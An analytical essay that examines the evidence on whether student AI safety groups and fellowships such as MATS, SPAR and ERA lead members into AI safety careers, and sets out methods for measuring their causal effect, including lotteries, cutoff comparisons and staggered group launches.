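Of the training programmes, MATS comes closest to identifying members of student AI safety groups. Its application form for summer 2026 asked what applicants had already done in AI safety, including courses and research programmes, and for how long. But MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* analyses only how many kinds of involvement each person ticked and how long ago they had started. Someone who had run a student group for two years could be counted the same as someone who had taken one short course two years earlier.

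A fault in the form showed people who had done a research programme the follow-up questions about courses, and vice versa, so the details would be hard to recover now.

The number of boxes ticked barely predicted whether any mentor would rank an applicant as someone to accept. If you picked one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the ranked one would have ticked more boxes about 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Length of involvement was a somewhat better predictor, at about 60%, but still a weak one. Student groups can still help an applicant, because they can lead a member to a first research project, and research skills make up half of the score that MATS gives applicants for its experimental projects.

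MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* tracks applicants' degrees and whether they are still studying, over three rounds in which completed applications grew from 878 to 2,210. MATS found that 48% of the 63 participants in winter 2023–24 were studying for a degree. Those students might have belonged to a student AI safety group at the time, and the other participants might have belonged to one earlier. Many participants were already committed to the field. When MATS asked what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24% expected to do alignment research on their own and 13% with a mentor.

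Programmes evidently see student groups as a good place to recruit. In 2023 MATS directed more of its advertising at student groups because the groups had been growing. SPAR began that year with 38 participants from the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere. It planned its next round with several local groups. Many early SPAR participants probably belonged to a student group, but nobody seems to have published how many.

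ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* gives short biographies of 30 people, which allow a rough count of group members. Four of the biographies mention a campus AI safety group: two at MIT, one at the University of Pennsylvania and one at Princeton. A fifth fellow was head of policy for the London School of Economics chapter of Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI policy.

Four out of 30 is 13%, but the true share could easily be higher. Other fellows had studied at Oxford, Harvard or Georgia Tech, which all have groups, and a biography of a few sentences may leave out a reading group. Three of the four had helped to run their group, and a biography is more likely to mention running a group than attending one. Only one of the four, an MIT undergraduate, says that the group got them interested in AI safety.

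Many of the others were too far into their careers for a student group to have played much part. They included a former US diplomat, a lawyer, and an analyst who had spent 13 years at Meta. Only five fellows were clearly undergraduates or had recently finished a first degree, and the four fellows who mention a group are all among them. Five people are too few to give a reliable rate, but student groups could supply most of a programme's youngest participants and still account for a small share of all participants.

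### Alumni of nine programmes

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 current and former participants in nine programmes, including MATS, GovAI and ERA. Clay recorded whether each person had done another fellowship before or after that one. Four of the programmes appear separately below.

| Programme | People | Earlier fellowship | Later fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |
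| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Talos (European AI policy) | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |

Clay was surprised that only 12.4% had done an earlier fellowship, and inferred that the programmes mostly recruit from outside the usual sequence of fellowships. That may be true, but student groups are also outside that sequence. The ERA fellow who had led the group at Pennsylvania mentions no earlier fellowship, so he would count among the other 87.6%. The share of former group members in that 87.6% could be anywhere from almost none to almost all.

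Groups often recommend going from SPAR to MATS, but Clay found only 13 people who had gone directly between the two, in either direction, which is at most 6% of the people from MATS in the data. The figure may be higher today, because Kairos has made SPAR five times larger since taking it over.

In policy, 13 people had moved directly between ERA and GovAI. Catherine Brewer did so before joining Open Philanthropy. About a fifth of ERA's alumni did another fellowship afterwards, so ERA is often an intermediate step. A reader of Clay's post did not think this was wasteful, since some people may need six months of support to change careers instead of three.

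### Where alumni go next

Alumni records cover only the part of a person's career path after a programme has selected them. In 2024, MATS published the results of a survey of people from its first four rounds, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned), and 29% were doing alignment research independently.

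Together those two groups make up 78% of respondents, or about 56 people. MATS must have had about 157 alumni from those rounds, so some 85 didn't answer. The share among all alumni would be 36% if none of those 85 worked on AI safety, and 90% if all of them did. The true share is probably between 36% and 78%, because people with good news have more reason to fill in a survey from a programme that helped them. One respondent said that MATS had made them feel out of place in the field and had slowed their involvement, and others who felt that way may not have wanted to answer.

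Some people choose independent research because they have a grant and a good idea, while others may be doing it because nobody has hired them. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt that it was worthwhile. Counting only jobs and internships gives about 35 people, or 22% of all alumni if none of the others had one.

Some alumni went back to recruiting students. One had interested more people at their university in alignment research and said their adviser would teach a course on AI safety the next semester. Student groups may therefore gain some members through MATS as well as supply it with participants.

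MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. The results are part of a collection of 31 analyses that MATS (2026) produced to improve its admissions. The collection has no named author and draws on applications to the programme, mentors' ratings and alumni surveys.

The results are hard to use because it is unclear what MATS means by "frontier lab". For the 106 respondents it could match to a recent cohort, MATS lists the share at an "AI safety org" and the share at a "frontier lab". Adding up the cohorts gives about 101 people (95%) in the first category and 86 (81%) in the second, so at least 81 people must be in both. A safety researcher at Anthropic could reasonably count as both, but it is very unlikely that four-fifths of respondents worked at companies like Anthropic.

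Other evidence from MATS gives more reason to doubt the 81%. Mentors thought that 41% of the participants they assessed in winter 2023–24 could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year. Most of those who stayed for the extension that spring were aiming for a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and did. Some may have joined one later.

The written summary doesn't fit the table well either. It gives the share of respondents at AI safety organisations as 50–80% or more, depending on the cohort, but no cohort in the table is below 83%. According to the summary, alumni credited MATS with giving them connections more often than with improving their skills, but 32 people named skills and 24 named professional connections.

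MATS itself treats the survey results as an upper bound, because the most engaged and successful alumni were most likely to respond. Clay found 218 people who had been through MATS, so the 123 responses represent at most 56% of those eligible. However, the analysts counted blank answers as "no", which tends to lower the results.

Other programmes publish high percentages with less explanation. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters notes that LASR Labs, a London research programme, says only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos gives a figure of 58 out of 83, or 70%, in an appeal for donations. Better unpublished evidence may exist. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that Coefficient Giving had investigated the programme's impact in detail several times but had never published the results.

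Even a perfect survey of MATS alumni would provide little information about ordinary group members. In a group of 100 members, perhaps 20 apply to MATS and one gets in. If 78% of MATS alumni work on AI safety, the group can expect an average of 0.78 safety researchers from this route, rather than the 78 that would result from applying the rate to all its members. The other 99 might still find AI safety jobs in other ways, but a survey of MATS alumni would not cover them.

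### Policy jobs

Evidence on policy careers is much more limited. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* says the organisation has supported more than 200 fellows and names 27 alumni with their employers. Four work at government AI institutes, three in the UK and one in the US. Another ten work at organisations that do policy research (RAND, GovAI, the Institute for Law & AI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies). None of the 27 is listed at a legislature or a government ministry.

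ERA presents these 27 as a selection, so the number in government among all 200 is at least four. The list is also out of date. It places Claire Dennis at GovAI, but according to a profile on the same page, she now works on AI governance at Microsoft. It also uses the American institute's old name, the US AI Safety Institute.

ERA doesn't say which of the 27 had belonged to a student group, but at least two names, Brewer and Alexander Davies, are familiar. Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute and has the same name as the student who founded Harvard's AI safety group. If he is the same person, he is one of the clearest examples of a student organiser in a government job, though his group was set up to produce technical researchers.

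The 2025 fellows fit this pattern. Three of the four who mention a campus AI safety group were in ERA's technical governance stream, which covers subjects such as forecasting what AI systems will be able to do. Of the 12 in its general governance stream, only the Encode member mentions one. Several of those 12 had already worked in diplomacy, lobbying or national security. People who understand AI may be able to move into policy from a student group, while others enter through an earlier career in government, but with so few people this is only a guess.

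Some people from technical programmes also go into government. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was working on AI policy for the US government, and Kidd mentioned two alumni at the UK institute that year.

Student policy groups are mostly too new to have results. The group at George Washington University became active in early 2026, so few of its members have had time to start a career. Its speakers included staff from Horizon and from TechCongress, which places people with technical skills in Congress. So members know which programmes to apply for, but there is no count of how many have applied or got in. Georgia Tech's group doesn't report how many of its members went into policy work either.

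### Whether a job at a frontier lab is a good outcome

Readers of MATS's retrospective on winter 2023–24 disagreed about frontier labs. In a survey for the programme's career fair, participants had shown most interest in Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash, a commenter who works in AI policy, suspected that most of them would do more good at a government AI institute, at METR or by starting something new. He argued that the labs are already popular and can pay far more than governments for technical talent. He also thought MATS had helped create the demand, because it chooses both the mentors and the participants.

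Neel Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a Google DeepMind employee, defended taking jobs on the labs' alignment teams. He argued that whoever builds human-level AI needs an excellent alignment team, and that some safety research requires direct access to the most advanced models. He also thought these teams were better places for new researchers to learn engineering, and was sceptical of inexperienced people founding organisations. But he agreed that it would be bad if participants were joining capabilities teams.

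Nanda and Akash disagreed mainly about where one more safety researcher would add most. Akash accepted that lab safety teams were sometimes the best place for a participant to go, and Nanda thought outside evaluators were valuable too. Where a researcher adds most depends partly on their skills, and a student who wanted to study how neural networks work internally had few employers outside the labs to choose from at the time.

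It is harder to tell whether people stay committed to safety once they work at a lab. Kidd acknowledged that well-meaning young researchers might come to care less about safety, or find it difficult to raise the alarm, and said MATS was planning a workshop on safety culture in labs. He was encouraged that mentors had rated the typical participant 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk, on a scale where 5 meant that someone might switch to other work if safety became too inconvenient.

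Another reader wasn't reassured, since many of the mentors worked at labs or closely with them. MATS then compared the ratings and found that mentors at labs gave their participants an average of 7.3, while other mentors gave an average of 8.0. Of the participants who scored 5 or less, 63% had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of those who scored 6 or more. Lab mentors may have been stricter judges, or they may have attracted less committed people, which the reader thought much more likely. If so, the people most likely to end up at a lab were also somewhat more likely to drift away from safety once there.

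### Safety jobs and capabilities jobs

Some people who enter the field through a training programme end up making AI more powerful. The available figures count them in different ways.

| Source | Figure | Whom it counts |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, comment in 2024 | 3.7% of surveyed alumni | People who say they work on capabilities |
| MATS, 2024 analysis | 1 of 72 respondents | People who say they work on capabilities |
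| Clay | About 4.5% of 647, or around 30 people | People at frontier labs outside explicit safety teams |
| Kidd, 2026 | 1 for every 8 in safety | MATS alumni in capabilities roles |

Clay gave the 4.5% figure, a rough estimate, in reply to a reader who asked how many alumni worked for the companies creating the risks. It could include people who work on policy or recruitment at a lab, and it leaves out capabilities work at smaller companies. The reader also asked for a breakdown by company, which Clay didn't have ready.

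By Kidd's ratio, capabilities roles make up 11% of the two kinds of job combined. In the 2024 analysis, about 35 people had jobs in alignment or control and one worked on capabilities. The newer ratio comes from following alumni over time, so it may include people who would not have answered a survey or who changed jobs later. More alumni may also be going into capabilities now. Either way, the 2024 survey probably understates the problem.

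Whether 8 to 1 is good enough depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does compared with the good a safety researcher does. In a comment on Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader used invented numbers to show how a programme could send many people into capabilities and still help. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that added 500 to each group would reduce the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher from 10 to 7. Safety would grow by 50% and capabilities by only 5%.

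This argument assumes that only the ratio matters. If the extra 500 capabilities researchers speed up the development of dangerous systems, the larger safety field has less time to prepare for them.

MATS once estimated that one safety researcher offsets 5 to 10 capabilities researchers, according to Longterm Wiki's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. In 2026 Kidd put the number closer to 100, though he didn't think 10 was unreasonable. MATS would do harm overall only if one capabilities researcher did more damage than eight safety researchers could offset, and all of these estimates imply far less damage than that.

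These are guesses by the people who run the programme. One reason they could be wrong is that some work that counts as safety may also advance capabilities. Another reader of Bergal's article argued that methods for making today's models behave well can help companies build stronger ones, without solving the problem of controlling an AI much more intelligent than people. If that is right, some of the eight should be counted partly as advancing capabilities.

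Second, Kidd's estimate concerns typical researchers, but a few exceptional people could matter more than all the rest. One commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, results of earlier efforts to get people to work on catastrophic risks, and that such efforts had probably done much more harm than good if those companies were included. A count of ordinary jobs would not capture the effect of a single founder, who could outweigh hundreds of researchers.

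Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, found that conclusion plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who blames these efforts for the labs must also credit them with the wider movement that takes AI risk seriously. Bergal agreed, and thought that without that movement the world would be facing the same risks with less awareness of them. She also expected recruitment to speed up AI much less from now on, because AI attracts so much money and interest anyway. Her argument is convincing when applied to a recruit who becomes an ordinary engineer, but less so for one who founds the next major lab.

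Habryka judges programmes by the incentives in the jobs they lead to. He is wary of programmes that mostly send people to jobs where they will be rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and prefers those that put people in positions to help others understand what is happening. He would therefore not automatically count a safety job at a frontier lab as a success.

The ratio is probably less favourable for student groups than for MATS. MATS looks for people motivated by safety and deliberately pays less than industry, which discourages some people who mainly want a career in AI. Student groups accept many more people and ask much less of them. Some people in the field know of graduates who learned about AI safety, couldn't find a safety job and went into capabilities instead, and of others who were applying for both kinds of job.

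In an online discussion of university groups, one participant guessed that the groups produced roughly one capabilities researcher for every 20 safety researchers, and another expected the share in capabilities to be higher. The first participant pointed out that students who join such a group are usually interested in AI already, so many of those who go into capabilities might have done so anyway.

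## Why it is hard to show that a group caused a career

The same doubt applies to the safety researchers a group lists as successes, since some of them would have entered the field anyway. Statisticians describe the problem with two quantities for each student. Y₁ is the student's outcome with the group, and Y₀ is the same student's outcome without it. Each is 1 if the student works on AI safety five years later and 0 if they don't. The group's causal effect on the student is the difference:

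effect = Y₁ − Y₀

An effect of 1 means that the student entered the field because of the group, and an effect of 0 means the group made no difference. The effect can also be −1. For example, a student who would have become a safety researcher might take a badly run course and decide that the field isn't serious, and she wouldn't appear in any list of placements.

Ines is an invented student who takes a course in her second year. Once she has joined the group, researchers can observe Y₁, her outcome as a member, but never Y₀, the outcome she would have had otherwise. They can still estimate the average Y₀ of all members if they can find people who resemble the members in everything except membership. Other students at the same university usually differ from members in other ways too.

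Suppose a university has 1,000 computing students and 100 of them join its AI safety group. Most who join are already keen on AI safety. Without the group, 20% of keen students would enter the field and nobody else would. Joining raises any student's chance by five percentage points.

| | Members | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 100 | 900 |
| Already keen | 80 | 45 |
| Would enter the field without the group | 16 (16%) | 9 (1%) |
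| Actually enter the field | 21 (21%) | 9 (1%) |

Suppose 21% of a group's members enter the field, compared with 1% of other students, and 16% of the members would have entered it without the group. The group then accounts for only five points of the 20-point gap between members and other students. Members are 21 times as likely as other students to enter the field, but the group multiplied their chances by only about 1.3. The attributable fraction should be calculated from the 1.3.

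The organiser could compare keen members with keen non-members. In this example, that gives the right answer, 25% against 20%, because each student is either keen or not. Real students are keen to different degrees, and those who join are probably the keenest.

### An ordinary comparison and a lottery on the same campus

*Do Learning Communities Increase First Year College Retention?* (Azzam, Bates and Fairris, 2022) uses a lottery to check this kind of comparison, which is rarely possible. At a large American public university, first-year students could volunteer for a programme in which they took a year-long themed course together and met their professors. Over two years 1,565 students applied, and the university chose 824 of them by lottery.

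Lottery winners were about two percentage points more likely than losers to return for a second year, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers then ignored the lottery and compared everyone who took the programme with everyone who didn't, as universities often do. This comparison showed gains of 2.7 to 5.2 percentage points, most of them clearly significant.

Adjusting for grades, test scores and family income moved the estimate further from the lottery result, from 3.8 points to about 5. Applicants had weaker grades and poorer families than their classmates, which lowered their predicted chance of returning. Yet applicants who never took part were 3.8 points more likely to return than similar students who hadn't applied. Azzam and colleagues suspect that qualities such as determination explain this difference. Student records don't include those qualities or an interest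 in AI safety.

After allowing for lottery winners who stayed away and losers who got in, the programme's estimated gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 7. That range includes the larger estimates, so the lottery doesn't prove that the programme was useless. The gap among students who never took part is better evidence of selection. The university had meanwhile extended the programme to students who hadn't volunteered, largely because of an in-house study that relied on the ordinary comparison.

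### Four organisations and one career

Suppose Ines joins a student group, goes to a weekend workshop, completes a SPAR project, gets into MATS, and then starts a research job. All four organisations list her career among their outcomes, so a funder who adds up their reports counts it four times.

Replacing the lists with true counterfactual effects wouldn't fix the total. Suppose Ines needed the group, because she would never have heard of the field otherwise, and MATS, because her employer recruited her there. She also needed a reference from a researcher, and she had met two who would have written one, the first at the workshop and the second through SPAR. She would have had no career in the field if either the group or MATS had been missing, so each has an effect of one career. She would still have had a reference if either the workshop or SPAR had been missing, so each of those has an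 effect of zero. The four effects add up to two careers, although Ines has only one.

The Shapley value divides a joint result into shares that add up to the whole. Each organisation's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the four could join. In this example, the credit in each order goes to the organisation that completes the set Ines needed. The workshop gets it if the order is group, MATS, workshop, SPAR, and MATS gets it if the order is workshop, group, SPAR, MATS.

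| Organisation | Careers it lists | Careers lost without it | Orders in which it gets the credit | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student group | 1 | 1 | 10 of 24 | 42% |
| Workshop | 1 | 0 | 2 of 24 | 8% |
| SPAR | 1 | 0 | 2 of 24 | 8% |
| MATS | 1 | 1 | 10 of 24 | 42% |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 24 of 24 | 100% |

A funder who used the Shapley values in the last column would count Ines once. But calculating them requires knowing whether she would have become a researcher under each of the 16 combinations of the four organisations, from none to all. Only one of those combinations happened, so the calculation depends on more unobservable facts than the original question did.

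The shares also depend on who is on the list. Ines could reasonably be on it because she did the work, and adding her reduces the group's share from 42% to 30%. Adding a professor or a friend would reduce it further.

A share of credit also doesn't help much in deciding what to fund. If a funder closes the group, the field loses Ines's whole career, even though the group's share of the credit is only 42%. If the funder sees that neither the workshop nor SPAR has an effect by itself and closes both, the field also loses her.

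Real careers raise the same problem. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative presents Parv, now at METR, as one of its successes, and Astra could too.

### Whether someone else would have taken the place

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 round. Mentors ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 of those and put the other 63 on its waiting list. If a student group coaches a member well enough to win the last offer, somebody else moves to the waiting list, and the field gains only the difference between the member's work and the work that person would have done.

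Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, counts a placement as growth in the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the role. None of the 17 programmes in the audit has published anything on whether someone equally good was available. The closest attempt Thomas-Walters found was by 80,000 Hours, which reports 15 placements in which an employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

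The person who misses out may be just as good, as far as anyone can tell. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who reassessed 60 junior safety researchers. The ratings often changed by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and one of the two who did best had first been rated "below average".

Displaced applicants don't necessarily leave the field. Someone who misses out on a place at MATS may take one at Astra and displace another person there. This continues until someone gives up or an organisation adds a place. Some programmes do add places. A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said that a programme can admit everyone who meets a fixed standard, whether that is 15 people or 25. Under that policy, a student group can prepare another good applicant without displacing anyone.

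How much a group adds also depends on the type of job its members take. Thomas-Walters quotes an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research programmes in 2026, while the field lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. A group that produces another junior researcher therefore probably adds less than its list suggests. A former member who founds an organisation may add more, because the organisation will create jobs for other people.

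To measure replacement, Thomas-Walters suggests briefly asking hiring managers, just after they have hired someone, which other finalists they had and how they would have filled the job without that person.

### A year gained and a career gained

If the group brings Ines into the field in 2029 instead of 2031, as in the earlier case, the value of the speed-up depends on when work matters. If she works until the end of 2048 and every year is equally valuable, she contributes 20 years instead of 18, so the speed-up accounts for a tenth of her contribution. If only work done before 2033 matters, she contributes four years instead of two, and the speed-up accounts for half of her contribution. If only work done before 2031 matters, it accounts for all of it.

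People who agree on every fact about a group's members can still disagree about how much the group achieved, because the value of starting a career sooner depends on how soon AI will become dangerous. Ryan Kidd, replying to the audit, wrote that the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, because human-level AI may be only a few years away. In an earlier survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. On Kidd's view, those months are valuable, and the 85 careers that the course sped up, according to *2022 AI alignment course*, might matter more than the 20 it credits to the course itself.

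Checking members' careers only once can't show whether a group led more people into AI safety careers or just helped them start sooner. *Unpacking the Long-Term Impact of Holistic Supports for Community College Students* (2026) deals with the same problem in a randomised trial of a Chicago-area programme that gives students money, tutoring and career advice. After three years, students who were offered the programme had earned more degrees, but they might simply have finished sooner. The gain remained after eight years, so the programme had produced additional degrees. A student group could compare its members with a fair comparison group two years after a course and again after five. If the gap had closed by the second check, the group had mostly helped people start sooner.

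### Late results, lost contact and funding

A short follow-up can also miss an effect. *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) reports an experiment that randomly assigned qualified high-school applicants to an offer from one of three science and engineering programmes or to no offer. Of those without an offer, 88% went straight to a four-year college, and the offers raised that share by at most four points. But six years after leaving school, 64% of those with an offer from either of the two residential programmes had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 52% of those without an offer.

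Few student groups could follow people for that long. Organisers graduate too, members lose their university email addresses, and new organisers may not know who took the course three years earlier. Losing contact with members biases the results in much the same way as dropout from a course does.

Organisers also know that funders want to see members go into AI safety careers. A group that studies its own effect might find none, and it has little to gain from taking that risk when no other group does. Only two of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. None of the 17 had chosen its measures of success before a round began, so staff could pick the most flattering one afterwards without meaning to mislead.

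Kidd suspected that AI Safety Camp paid for an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had less reason to. Outside pressure can help get assessments published. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published one that it had previously used only in a funding application. It includes a response rate and caveats but no comparison group, which ML4Good aims to add for its next round.

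### What members' own accounts can establish

People know a good deal about their own careers, including whether they had accepted a job at a bank, whether they had heard of AI safety before joining the group, and who told them to apply to MATS. If organisers ask about plans on the application form, applicants answer before later success can affect how they remember those plans.

There is some evidence that students' plans when they join a program help predict whether it will affect their careers. Jung, Robinson and Loeb (2025), in *Tutor-to-Teacher Pipeline*, studied a fellowship in which American college students tutor schoolchildren. Tutoring made students outside education degrees 14 percentage points more likely to apply to become teachers, but had little effect on education students, who had already committed to teaching. If AI safety is similar, a group should get more credit for the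 careers of members who joined without plans to work in the field, though perhaps not for all of them.

Kairos says that many of its 80 or so people in full-time jobs had no contact with other programmes. This is weaker evidence, because a student who found SPAR in September might otherwise have found Astra in October, and would have had no reason to keep looking once SPAR had accepted them.

Asking people directly what would have happened gives even weaker evidence, because they have to imagine a life they didn't lead. In the MATS survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" could mean a chance of one in ten. Thomas-Walters thinks it is more revealing that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, since people that motivated might have got into research anyway. That is plausible,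 although a motivated student may still not find a mentor.

Animal Advocacy Careers (2022), a nonprofit that helps people find jobs in animal protection, interviewed people who had found jobs and turned their answers into a discounted count. One unit is roughly the value of adding a new top candidate to the field who takes an average job at an effective charity. It credited its online course with five units by then. A student group could do the same, and "the equivalent of four new researchers" would be more informative than "15 placements". However, the discount would still be a guess, and the interviews leave out anyone the course discouraged.

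Self-reports are most useful for setting limits on how large or small a group's effect could be. If 12 of a group's 15 successful members had applied to SPAR before joining, the group can't take credit for all 15 careers. If none of the 15 had heard of the field before joining, it is hard to believe the group had no effect. In cases between these, measuring the effect requires a fair comparison group, not better interviews.

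### Drawing lots for places on a course

The most reliable way to create a comparison group is a lottery. Organisers of a course with more applicants than places would first remove unqualified applicants and then draw lots among the rest. Winners and losers would be equally keen on average, so a later difference in their careers would be due to the course or to chance.

Ruling out chance takes a lot of people. The number needed in each arm of a trial (the winners are one arm and the losers the other) is roughly

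n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the share of losers who enter the field and p₂ is the share of winners. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the course raises the share from 5% to 10%, the sum is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per arm.

Georgia Tech's technical course accepted about 58 of 150 applicants in autumn 2025. Even if the organisers had chosen participants at random from all 150, they would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting that rise. For an 80% chance, the course would have had to raise the share from 5% to about 22%, a surprisingly large effect for a few weeks of discussion.

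Several groups could run the lottery together. Eight courses with 58 places each would provide 464 winners, and enough losers to compare them with if at least 58 qualified applicants missed out on each course. Harvard's technical course also turns away about half of its applicants. Kairos supports organisers at dozens of universities and could coordinate a joint trial in a single autumn.

A real trial would need more people, because people don't always do what the lottery assigns. In Azzam and colleagues' study, 21% of winners never turned up and 15% of losers got in anyway. At those rates, a five-point effect would produce a gap of only 3.2 points between winners and losers, so the trial would need about 1,000 people per arm.

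A small trial can detect the effect of an intensive programme. *Evaluation of the College Possible Program* randomised 238 high-school students and found that two years of preparation raised enrolment at four-year colleges by more than 15 percentage points. An introductory course takes far less of a student's time, so its effect may be too small for a trial of that size to detect.

Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two trials of careers advice in the effective altruism movement. One tested a nine-week online course with 321 applicants, and the other tested a one-hour advice call with 134. The organisation registered its plans in advance, offered the service to a randomly chosen half, approximately, of each set of applicants and turned the rest down. Six months after people applied, it asked about their career plans, actions and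 attitudes. It interpreted the answers as tentative evidence that both services helped, although attitudes hardly changed.

The evidence is weak. More people in the control groups did not answer the final survey, so the remaining groups were no longer truly random. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Only 42 of the 161 people with a place on the course finished it. Even the larger trial could have reliably detected only a very large change, such as a rise from 5% to 14% in the share entering a field.

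The organisers also looked up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn, which avoids the problem of unanswered surveys. They thought the results looked promising, but they checked only 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, and most career changes take longer. A commenter suggested repeating the search later with a rater who didn't know which service each applicant had received. Nobody appears to have done this, though it would take little effort.

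No student group or AI safety programme appears to have published a randomised trial. Kidd gave several reasons for not running one at MATS. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own participants, so randomly assigning them weaker participants could drive mentors away, and the results would take 6 to 18 months or more. These objections are much weaker for an introductory course, where mentors aren't choosing a research partner and organisers often turn away good applicants already.

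A lottery may still feel unfair to the strongest applicants. Organisers could admit a few of them outright, leave them out of the comparison, and draw lots among the rest. But they would then not learn how the programme affects the people who may matter most. The ML4Good commenter guessed that the best three of 15 participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters, replying to another reader with a similar concern, argued that such people are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may change less for them than for borderline applicants.

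Organisers would have to decide what to do when applicants who lost the lottery apply again. If they all took the course the following term, the trial would measure only the effect of taking it one term earlier.

### Comparing people just above and below a cut-off

Some programmes score every applicant and admit those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly identical, so if their later careers differ sharply, the programme is probably the cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

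Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, compared applicants who scored just above and just below the admission cutoff for Teach For America, which places recent graduates in schools in poor areas for two years. The organisation began combining its interview marks into a single score in 2007. Interviewers didn't know what the cutoff would be, so they couldn't adjust their marks to get a particular applicant just past it. About a year after their service ended, participants were 43 percentage points more likely to work in education than they would have been without the programme.

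Only 31% of the 2007 applicants answered the survey, although response rates were similar just above and below the admission cutoff. Some participants may also have simply stayed in the profession where Teach For America had placed them. A student group's weekly dinner discussion probably has an effect much smaller than 43 points.

Part-time tutoring is closer to what student groups offer. Jung and colleagues studied a tutoring fellowship, also run by Teach For America, by comparing about 6,000 applicants on either side of its admission cutoff. Tutoring raised the share who later applied to the main teaching programme from 6.7% to nearly 19%. But not everyone who applies becomes a teacher, and the researchers couldn't see who had gone into teaching by another route. Some tutors may have chosen Teach For America over an ordinary teaching course. Similarly, a student group could raise applications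 to MATS by attracting people who would otherwise have studied AI safety in a PhD.

Thomas-Walters proposes this design for AI safety programmes, with full-time work in the field 18 months after the decision as the main outcome. The programmes already have applicants' admission scores, and researchers could find most of their careers online. The scores seem imprecise enough that applicants just above and just below the cutoff would be similar. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that a fifth of its strong participants had received only a neutral rating as applicants, and that it had probably rejected some good people. Georgia Tech's organisers also call their selection "noisy".

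Even at MATS, which looks like the obvious place to compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff, an effect on careers would be very hard to detect. Summer 2026 was the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally, and on its largest track it used a composite score to choose about 600 people who could apply to individual mentors. Of the 638 people on that track who reached the mentors, 107 received an offer, and the share was probably lower among those just above the cutoff. Most people on both sides of the cutoff therefore never took part in MATS, so the comparison could easily miss an effect on the few who did.

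A simpler approach would be to compare the 126 people who received offers with the 63 on the waiting list. But mentors preferred the people with offers, so the comparison would probably make MATS look more effective than it is. The gap would also have to be more than 20 points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling data from several programmes.

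Few student groups could run a study on their own that compares applicants just above and just below an admissions cutoff. The group would need to score every applicant and admit strictly by the cutoff. Only applicants near the cutoff are much use for the comparison, so the study would need more applicants than a lottery would. A lottery among borderline applicants would also be easier to run and to explain to them.

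Researchers should publish their definition of success before they see any results, whichever design they choose. One reader of the audit pointed out that a programme could quickly analyse its own past applicants and publish the results only if they were favourable.

### Starting groups in a random order

A lottery for course places can't measure everything a group does, because applicants who lose may still attend its talks, befriend winners or hear about SPAR from a flatmate. Comparing whole universities would capture those effects.

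Kairos plans to help start more groups at top universities, and these will probably begin at different times. Researchers could count how many students from each university enter the field before and after its group begins, and compare the change with the change at universities whose groups have not started yet. News that interests students everywhere, such as the release of a powerful new model, would affect both sets of universities, so it would be less likely to explain a difference between them.

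A group usually starts when a keen student decides to start it, and that student may have keen friends who would have entered the field without it. To separate the group's effect from theirs, the timing of its start would need to be random. Kairos could find founders at 20 universities, choose ten at random to begin this year and ask the other ten to wait. A founder in her final year may graduate before her turn comes, but if Kairos can't support all 20 at once, some founders will have to wait anyway.

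Suppose a university normally sends two graduates a year into AI safety and a group doubles that to four. In one year, ten universities with groups would send about 40 graduates into the field, and ten without would send about 20. Chance alone wouldn't usually hide a gap that large. But universities differ widely in how many students they send into the field, so researchers would need several years of earlier data from each one.

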